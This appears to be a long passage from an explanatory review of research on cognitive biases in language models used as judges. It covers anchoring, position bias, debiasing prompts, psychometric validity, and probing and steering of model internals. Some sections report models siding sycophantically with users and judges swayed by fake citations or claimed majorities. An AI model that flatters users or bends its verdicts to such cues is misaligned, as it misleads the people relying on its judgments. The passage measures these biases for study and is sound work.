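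Something like this happened in an experiment by Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also asked each question with both left out. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the blind ones, measured in log-odds. (A shift of 3.85 would raise the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 98%.)

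| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave without the information. The last row is especially striking because the prompt contained a clean version of the case and told the model to consider nothing else. Some of the extra distance may come simply from adding text to the prompt. Adding a similar instruction to the blind version would show how much.

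An instruction can also reverse a bias. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of 60 disputes in which one party was the user, and it tended to side with the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user instead. Jhang found a milder overcorrection in a test of hindsight bias. Jhang told three models how an event had turned out, then asked them to ignore this and estimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. They gave the actual outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't been told it.

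Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that has never seen the cue. When Christian and Mazor supplied such a copy's answer, the models usually adopted it, and their decisions came closer to those made without the cue than with any of the instructions. In the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Some of the bias therefore returned because the informed model made the final decision. A developer can avoid this by using the copy's verdict directly.

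A model can also remove cues from its own prompt. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), models checked a prompt sentence by sentence, named any bias that a sentence might cause, rewrote the prompt, and repeated this until they found no more bias. In one test, GPT-4o classified statements from central-bank meetings. The prompt contained three misleading sentences, one of which said that most people preferred the wrong answer. With the original prompt, GPT-4o classified 19% of the statements correctly. Adding a warning about bias raised accuracy to 50%, rewriting the prompt in one go raised it to 88%, and the sentence-by-sentence method raised it to 96%. Showing the model examples of biased and unbiased answers lowered accuracy to 8%.

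As in the authority test, the misleading sentences always pointed to the wrong answer, so removing them could only help. In practice, the model might also delete a majority opinion that is good evidence.

Blinding also has limits, because it works best when the cue is separate from the work, as an author's name or an earlier score is. Formatting is also fairly easy to remove, by converting all answers to plain text before the judge reads them, and it is often worth removing. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with the same content but different formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But removing a confident tone requires rewriting the answer, and deleting its citations would also remove the genuine ones.

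### Which remedies have been tested on judges

Soumik also tested nine remedies on the five judges, measuring how often the judges' verdicts matched human preferences. The most successful remedy combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and a second call with the two answers in reverse order. If the two calls disagreed, the result was a tie. This combination raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

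Reduced bias doesn't fully explain these gains. Reversing the order of the answers is meant to correct for favouring whichever comes first, but these judges hardly did that to begin with. Reversing the order alone still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, possibly because people also call many close pairs a tie.

The table shows where researchers have tried each technique.

| Technique | On judges | On other tasks |
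|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Step-by-step instructions | Management vignettes, price negotiations |
| Restating the anchor | No | Management vignettes |
| Warnings | Seven biases, earlier scores | Negotiations, classification |
| Reviewing one's own answer | Seven biases | Stereotype questions |
| Considering the opposite | No | Only prompts with two hints |
| Several estimates in one response | No | Estimates and probability questions |
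| Natural frequencies | No | Probability questions |
| Rewording, then revising | No | Stereotype questions |
| Prejudice interventions | No | Stereotype questions |
| Removing the cue | Earlier scores, expert notes | Decisions about people, disputes |

Of the debiasing techniques, removing the cue has the most support in model judges, because most experiments on them use a prompt without the cue as the control. Kapetanovic and colleagues, for example, used a control prompt without an earlier score, which also shows what hiding that score from the judge would achieve.

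No study in the table varied the length of a judge's reasoning. But a low earlier score also lowered the marks given by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't make a judge immune to this bias.

A developer testing one of the other techniques on a judge should add the cue, such as a citation of an expert, to good answers as well as bad ones. The technique may simply make the judge stricter with any answer that cites an expert, which changes its criterion but not its discriminability. If only the bad answers cite experts, this added strictness will look like better judgment.

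## Whether psychology test scores predict how a model judges

Testing a judge with cues on good and bad answers requires labelled examples. Giving each candidate model a published battery of vignettes and choosing the one with the lowest bias scores is easier, but it works only if the scores have predictive validity, meaning that they forecast behaviour outside the test. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list predictive validity among seven kinds of validity in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They argue that researchers have studied the consistency of model judges much more than their validity.

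### What the scores would have to predict

The claim that vignette biases carry over to judging can mean that the same bias appears in both settings, that it has the same direction in both, or that the models most biased on vignettes are also the most biased judges. Vignette scores help someone choose a judge only if the third is true.

Suppose models A, B and C have anchoring scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in vignettes, and mark work down by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively, when shown a low earlier score. All three show anchoring in both settings, in the same direction as humans, but a developer who picked A for its low vignette score would get the judge most affected by anchoring.

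Anchoring appears both in psychology vignettes and in judging, where a low earlier score lowers most judges' marks. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) distinguishes biases that models show across many tasks, which may extend to judging, from biases specific to judging. But no published study seems to have measured the same bias in vignettes and in judging across enough models to compare how the models rank. *CogBias* (2026) comes closest, testing models with irrelevant anchors and checking whether reversing a pair of items changes their choice. However, it covers only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three models match one time in six. The two tests also measure different biases, anchoring and order effects.

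### Questionnaires and behaviour

There is better evidence on rankings for prejudice and morality. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores of 16 of the models with their behaviour in everyday tasks. The sexism questionnaire asks for agreement with statements such as "Women are too easily offended." In the matching task, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in stated race, and for morality, they gave advice on dilemmas.

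Correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to score better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of all 16 models.

Models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaires did tend to have higher racism scores too (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. So a correlation between two psychological tests is not evidence that either one predicts what a model will do.

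Model size may explain part of the negative result for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to have better questionnaire scores but larger racial gaps in the neighbourhoods they recommended. The gap was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. But a very small model may look fair only because it doesn't know which neighbourhoods are rich and so chooses more or less at random.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' personality scores were stable but did not consistently predict their behaviour. Even in people, self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlate at only about 0 to 0.20, according to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026). *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) suggests that broad human personality traits may be the problem, because they predict specific behaviour poorly in people too. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument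 Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from models' own behaviour and found the same gap between self-report and behaviour for every trait except verbosity. Vignettes may predict judging better than these results suggest, because they record a model's choice, whereas questionnaires ask about its attitudes.

### How many models a study needs

Sixteen models are too few to rule out that a psychology test usefully predicts how a model judges. If there were no relationship, chance would still routinely produce correlations anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Even with 20 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

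Noisy measurements make a relationship harder to find. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. Noise in either test shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of vignette test × reliability of judging test)

If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the square root of their product is about 0.55, so even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.55. A study of 20 models would fail to detect it more than a quarter of the time. A true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to 0.33, and detecting that with 80% probability takes about 70 models.

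Reliabilities this low are realistic. Jung and colleagues' published scores for the reference letters imply a reliability of about 0.49 for a single run and 0.83 for the average of five. These figures account only for noise between runs. Changing the letters would add more noise, as would retraining the model, since copies trained with different random seeds can have quite different bias scores.

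### One extra message

A model's vignette scores may not even predict its vignette scores in a slightly different setting. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 on scenarios for nine biases from the 30-bias management benchmark. Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that displayed one of the nine biases. The table shows the average absolute bias score.

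| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the fourth most biased when no message came before the vignette and the least biased when a neutral message did. The rank correlation between the two conditions is 0.57, which could be chance with so few models. A grading prompt differs from a vignette by much more than one neutral message, so a model's bias ranking on vignettes may not predict its ranking as a judge.

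The biased messages raised the average bias score in six of the eight models, but mainly because adding any message raised it. In most models, a biased message produced less bias than a neutral one. Users also did not pass on their particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message showing the bias under test lowered the score by 0.020 compared with a neutral message, and a message showing a different bias lowered it by 0.026. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that rose consistently in every model.

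These figures need some caution because they include random inconsistency as bias, as the original benchmark's averages do. The paper also describes its score in two incompatible ways, once as a ratio from −1 to 1 and once as 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Fifteen judges under the same bias tests

Predicting how a model judges would be easier if some models were generally more biased than others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) offer a way to check this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They ran 12 bias tests, mostly taken from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), on seven ordinary model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models compared pairs of answers before and after the researchers added a cue or swapped the answers.

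Some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't, so the researchers subtract those changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

Solar Decide, one of the typed models, changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. But it also changed 9.5% when it received the same prompt twice, so swapping the answers raised the rate by about 15 percentage points.

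Among the typed models, the choice of test explained 25% of the variation in how far the probabilities moved. The choice of model explained only 1.4%, and the combination of test and model explained another 6%. The models hardly differed in their general level of bias, so a vignette battery had little to predict. At best, a vignette about one bias might predict a judge's reaction to that same bias.

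The published results also let us calculate whether one bias predicts another across all 15 judges. With that many judges, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without cues, and position bias | −0.92 |
| Position bias, and the effect of a famous model's name | 0.70 |
| Position bias, and the effect of a claimed majority | 0.17 |
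| Accuracy without cues, and the effect of a claimed majority | 0.01 |
| Effect of a claimed majority, and of a fake citation | −0.03 |

Accuracy and position bias are partly linked by definition, because a judge that favours one position will choose more wrong answers. A buyer can still learn a lot about position bias from an ordinary accuracy test, so a vignette would need to provide information that the accuracy test doesn't. But accuracy does not predict whether a judge will follow a claimed majority, so a buyer has to test for that separately.

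Even a closely related model's results can be a poor predictor of how a model judges. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 points. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed models built from it, had excesses of 26 and 27 points.

The direction of a bias isn't safe to assume either. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it came with an invented citation, which is what research on people would suggest. The other 14 judges chose it less often. (Distrust may have been sensible, since one citation credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest.)

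### Rankings that change between judging tests

Two tests of judging can also rank the same models differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The rank correlation between these two benchmarks, calculated from the published scores for the 21 judges, is about 0.5. A vignette about a manager's budget is less like grading than either benchmark is, so it would be surprising if it predicted judging better than one benchmark predicts the other.

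Part of the reshuffling comes from the narrow range of scores on MT-Bench, 0.38 to 0.51, where small differences move a judge several places. On JudgeBench the range is 0.27 to 0.88. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues warn that judges look much better when agreement isn't corrected for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement accounts for only part of that gap. If the three verdicts (either answer or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and the kappa would be 0.77. The rest of the gap is probably because the 85% leaves out the pairs that people called ties.

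The audit also shows that a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges tested, 0.992. But it preferred the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could feasibly test whether a model's vignette results predict how it judges, since Knipper and colleagues have already run vignettes on 45 models. To test anchoring, a researcher could give each model two separate sets of vignettes, then have it grade two separate sets of answers that experts had already marked. Each grading prompt would include a random earlier score, either high or low. The grading should resemble real work, because many earlier studies compared questionnaires with tasks that were themselves much like questionnaires, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize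 LLM Behavior* (2025) points out.

Comparing scores on the two sets of vignettes would show how reliable those scores are, and the same kind of comparison would show how reliable the grading is. If both reliabilities were 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.48, and a study would need about 32 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A high correlation would still need checking. If the anchoring vignettes predicted position bias just as well, they would probably be measuring general ability, so the researcher should test whether adding vignette scores improves a prediction based on accuracy and model size. The result should also hold for model families left out of the original analysis.

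### What to test directly

Few developers would need vignettes even if they predicted judging, because direct tests are cheap. Lukassen and colleagues' full set of about 15,000 requests cost between $0.26 and $3.11 for a typed decision model in its standard format, and between about $5 and $111 for an ordinary judge. A developer testing only two or three cues needs far fewer requests.

The test should use the exact model, prompt and answer format that the developer plans to use, with examples from the real task whose correct verdicts are known. Some of the examples should be close calls. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

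The developer should first send each prompt twice unchanged, to see how often verdicts change by chance, and then reverse the order of the answers. The next tests should add cues that the judge will meet in use, such as earlier scores, author names, vote counts or citations. Each cue should appear on the better answer in some pairs and on the worse answer in others. The median accuracy of the five judges from 2026 was 67% without a fake citation, 89% with one on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. A developer who put the citation only on worse answers would have concluded that fake citations make judges more accurate.

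If the judge will grade both matters of taste and matters of fact, the developer should test its accuracy on both, since Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell far between the two benchmarks. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model, because even closely related models can react very differently to the same cue. For example, Qwen3.8-27B and the two judges built from it reacted very differently to a claim of majority support.

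## What similarity to human bias does and does not license

A developer can test a judge for a bias without knowing whether people share it. The comparison with people is supposed to add a reason to expect the bias, along with ready-made explanations and remedies. It can do so only if an argument by analogy holds, and researchers seldom write that argument out:

1. The model responds to an experiment as people do.
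2. The feature that the experiment varies is as irrelevant for the model as it is for people.
3. Similar responses have similar causes.
4. So theories about human biases, and remedies for them, also apply to the model.

### Where the argument can fail

Models match the average size of a human bias more easily than they match the way it changes with circumstances. Two closely related papers, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) and *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), tested this with simulated conversations. Models told only to act like humans reproduced status-quo bias closely. But the models mostly failed to reproduce how mental load can change the strength of a bias in people. When the prompt described the humans as prone to cognitive biases, the models matched people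 better under load, but only because they exaggerated the bias in every case.

It is also hard to be sure that a feature is irrelevant. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* introduced SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions that a language model drafted and people checked. Sixty are comparison questions, which ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given figure and then ask for an estimate. On these, the 11 models tested had average anchoring indices between 0.28 and 0.62. Human studies usually find 0.4 to 0.6, so the models look much like people.

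But the figures used as anchors in these questions were good hints, because they all lie between half and twice the true value. For example, one question asks how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado farms use each year. The answer is 6.9, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. The researchers chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to have learned. A model that has not learned the answer can reasonably stay near the figure in the question, just as it can be rational to follow independent peers.

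Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to choose their anchors so that people would have no reason to think the numbers were informative. The other 40 SynAnchors questions are closer to this design. Each question mentions a stray number, such as where a slot machine stopped, before asking about something unrelated, such as the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 36.7% of the comparison questions and 12.8% of the stray-number questions. The criterion for anchoring differs between the two kinds of question, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect a lower rate for stray numbers if models follow anchors partly because they look informative.

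Even when a model's responses match people's and the feature is irrelevant, the causes may differ. Lin describes a test about social blunders, in which the reader has to work out whether a character knew that a remark was tactless. Llama 2 70B did better than both people and GPT-4, despite doing badly on most related tests. It had a fixed tendency to assume that characters were ignorant, which happened to produce correct answers on this test. When researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust, which showed that its original score had not come from social understanding.

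The SynAnchors study also tested a remedy based on the account of human bias that contrasts fast and slow thinking. The remedy was a prompt meant to interrupt the fast response by telling the model to set its own criteria for the answer before accepting any reference value. The study compared this prompt with three more ordinary remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of questions on which each model showed anchoring.

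| Remedy | Llama, comparison | Llama, stray number | Qwen, comparison | Qwen, stray number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background facts | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Reconsider the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Set own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Setting criteria first halved anchoring in Llama on the comparison questions and reduced it somewhat in Qwen. On the stray-number questions, measured anchoring was higher in both models with this remedy than with none. Some of that increase may not be anchoring, because the measure for these questions counts any large change in the estimate, even one away from the anchor. The human theory suggested the most successful remedy in the table, but a developer who adopted it without testing could have made things worse.

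### Four uses of the comparison

The comparison can be useful even if the argument doesn't completely succeed. How much support the comparison needs depends on what it is used for.

| Use | Example | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | This judge shows anchoring. | The shift recurs across items and wordings. |
| Source of hypotheses | An earlier score might affect this judge. | Human biases suggest tests worth running. |
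| Prediction | This model will be easily anchored when it grades essays. | Test scores forecast behaviour in new tasks. |
| Explanation | The judge starts from the earlier score and adjusts too little. | Experiments favour this cause over its rivals. |

Calling a judge "anchored" is harmless if it means only that a number in the prompt moved the score. But readers may take it as an explanation of the judge's behavior. A developer may assume that the judge adjusts too little from an earlier score, when the experiment showed only that the score moved.

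Psychology has been a productive source of hypotheses. Research on anchoring, for example, is a good reason to check whether an earlier score affects a model judge, and a developer who finds no effect has wasted little effort. But a list of human biases won't include any that models have and people don't.

Predictions need a track record, and so far the links between models' scores on psychology tests and their behaviour elsewhere are weak.

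Behaviour alone seldom identifies its cause. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares models' choices with a theory of human choice, argues that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism. It also claims that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, which is too strong, because two systems with the same mechanism can behave differently if they have different information, for example about the number of African countries.

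### Looking inside the model

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, distinguishes two ways of studying a model's internal workings. Researchers can look for activations that correlate with a behaviour, or they can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Only the second provides evidence of a cause.

The SynAnchors researchers did the second with Llama 3.1 8B, on ten questions where they had already found anchoring. They ran each question normally and recorded the activations. Then they ran it again after adding random noise to the key words, including the anchor. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activations for one word at one layer. If the restoration brings the model's answer back toward normal, that word mattered at that layer:

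recovery = distance(normal run, noisy run) − distance(normal run, restored run)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but no more than the subject of the question. The model's first answer, "higher" or "lower", hardly mattered, so the anchoring doesn't seem to come from staying consistent with that answer. The anchor words had an effect only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, so the researchers describe anchoring as shallow.

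That description may go too far. In a language model, later positions in the text pick up information from earlier ones. Once the position that produces the answer has picked up the anchor, restoring the anchor's own position makes no difference, even if the anchor's influence continues through every remaining layer. The experiment may therefore show where the answer position picks up the anchor rather than where the model forms the biased estimate. According to methodological work cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), this technique shows only a causal contribution under one set-up, and results can change a lot with the choice of method.

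*Anchors in the Machine* tried a simpler approach, measuring how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each possible answer. One small model, GPT-Neo, often gave higher estimates after the high anchor even though that anchor's measured contribution was lower. This mismatch doesn't establish an unusual mechanism, because the measured contribution is an average over all 101 answers from 0% to 100% and can't show whether the anchor made the high answers in particular more likely.

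*CogBias* illustrates how a bias detector can score well by detecting something else. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B whether a prompt was biased or neutral, and they were right more than 99% of the time. But the neutral prompts also contained an instruction that the biased ones lacked, such as to think carefully and rely on objective facts, and the probes had learned to recognise that instruction. They were nearly perfect even at the first layer, before a model has done much with the meaning of the text, and they reached 100% on all 30 judgment biases, even though the biases vary widely.

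Probes trained on one model failed on the other, with an average accuracy of 49.7%, which is about chance. *CogBias* takes this as a sign that each model represents biases in its own way. But the probes would still fail if both models represented a bias the same way, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, much as a grid reference from one map is useless on a map with a different grid.

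The researchers then redesigned the test so that both prompts contained a note about the same mental shortcut. One note encouraged the model to rely on the shortcut and the other discouraged it. The new probes averaged between 93.9% and 99.8%, depending on the family of biases, and the researchers concluded that they had found the biases themselves. But the two notes still differ in wording, and each family uses the same pair throughout, so a probe can succeed by detecting which note the model has read, whether or not the model used the shortcut.

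The table gives the results for each family, along with two remedies: a debiasing instruction and steering, which subtracts the direction associated with a bias from the model's activations while it answers.

| Bias family | Accuracy of the new probes | Effect of the instruction | Fall in bias score from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and sunk cost | 99.8% | Accuracy down 4.4 points | 27.9% |
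| Information processing, such as order effects | 98.2% | Accuracy down 1.1 points | 28.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 93.9% | Accuracy up 5.9 points | 29.7% |
| Response habits, such as picking the first option | 99.2% | Position independence up 40.5 points | 26.0% |

The instruction's effect varied widely even among the judgment biases. It raised accuracy by 6.6 points on framing but lowered it by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The large gain on response habits may not come from the instruction alone, because the researchers also shuffled the options in the published example.

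Steering the model's activations in random directions reduced bias about as well as steering them in the learned directions. At the strength used for this comparison, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight individual differences was statistically significant, and in three of them the random directions did better. So steering's apparently more consistent effect doesn't show that the learned directions are specifically related to bias, since disturbing the model may have been enough to lower the score.

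The researchers also report that steering left Llama's general abilities almost unchanged, but they measured those abilities at a steering strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The reductions for Llama in the table used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

Better evidence about a model's internals could show that its mechanism differs from a proposed human one. Researchers have found that a model given "cat" with "gato" and "dog" with "perro" can translate "house" because certain components detect the pattern in the prompt and apply it again. If a similar component caused anchoring by copying numbers from the prompt, a theory that explains anchoring as the adjustment of an estimate would be wrong about the model.

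Evidence of a shared mechanism is much harder to get. If researchers found a process inside a model that fitted a human theory, they would still have to show that people use it. In the SynAnchors study, researchers restored one step of Llama's processing and watched its estimate change, but nobody can do that with a person's thinking. The best substitute is probably to test both people and models on predictions where rival theories disagree.

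### Which human mechanism?

Researchers disagree about what causes anchoring in people, so there is no agreed human mechanism for a model to share. On the traditional account, people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, as Tversky and Kahneman's students seemed to do with the long multiplication. On a rival account, selective accessibility, asking whether a quantity is near the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with the anchor. According to the SynAnchors study, supporters of this rival account point out that incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, though they should if people were merely adjusting too little.

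The theories of anchoring suggest that people should try harder if the cause is too little adjustment, and consider the opposite if the cause is one-sided recall. The SynAnchors paper interprets Llama's sensitivity to "higher" and "lower" as a shallow form of selective accessibility, but it did not show that the model recalled facts that agreed with the anchor.

Psychologists disagree even about how strong loss aversion is in people. The reviews that Yechiam and Tarabeih used reported quite different strengths, so whether GPT-4o's slight loss aversion counts as human-like depends on which review one believes.

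### Diagnostic tools, valid measures and stand-ins

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that bias tests are useful diagnostic tools because they can reveal tendencies that ordinary benchmarks miss, but that such tests do not prove a model thinks like a person. In their view, suggestibility in a model differs from suggestibility in a person, and a model's biases may come from its training data or from how the software picks words. They warn against both denying that a machine has any psychological organisation and inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour.

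This position is sensible, and the useful experiments on judges mostly fit it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin go further and propose combining many such tests into a profile of a model's stable dispositions, to guide decisions about when to trust the model. They would limit each profile to a particular domain and model version. Even that may be too broad, since adding one neutral message before a vignette changed which model looked least biased.

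Lin's review sets a more demanding standard. Its dual-validity framework combines two requirements that psychologists have usually treated separately: researchers must show what a score means and that the experiment supports the causal claim. A steady score isn't enough. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same reading every time, but that reading is just the top of its scale. For a score to measure anxiety in a model, the model must have something that counts as anxiety, and changes in it must cause the score to change.

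The second requirement can be hard to meet even in a simple experiment. In the pricing study Lin describes, the model treated a higher price as a sign that the whole market had changed. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt would fix this, but it makes those prices unnaturally prominent. Telling the model about the experimental design restored a believable demand curve, but it may also have changed the process the researchers wanted to study. Such a change is plausible, since just naming the experiment greatly increased the framing effect that Bose measured.

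Lin requires more evidence as the purpose moves from using a model as a tool, to describing its behaviour, to simulating people, to explaining human thought. A model judge counts as a tool here, because the developer cares about the essay and not about the model's psychology. The judge has to be accurate, give stable verdicts when the wording changes, and attach realistic probabilities to those verdicts. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether its reaction to an earlier score is "really" anchoring.

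Some researchers think models already meet human standards of validity. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older GPT and Llama models a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. They report that the answers generally passed the usual checks, such as whether related questions get related answers, although Llama 2 fell short on one. But each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the prompt for each new question included all the previous answers. A model that merely keeps its answers consistent with the earlier text would also pass that check. Lin warns about this problem in general, and asking each question in a separate conversation would be a fairer test.

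Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people need a closer match than either of the other groups. Using models is reasonable for a quick guess at an average effect, for example to decide which version of an experiment to run on people. The case is weaker for estimating the size of an effect or the differences between individuals. In *Anchors in the Machine*, the answers of six small models typically moved 7 percentage points between the anchors of 10 and 65, compared with 20 points in the original human experiment. The questions were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the paper itself cautions against substituting models for participants. Models can also copy biases described in their training data, so a simulated experiment might only reproduce the published finding.

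The analogy can also mislead us about people. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a tendency to conclude that people think like language models because the two produce similar language. That conclusion leaves out people's bodies, emotions, upbringing and accountability to others. If a model trained only on text shows a framing effect, then learning from text is enough to produce one, but people's framing effects may still have a different source.
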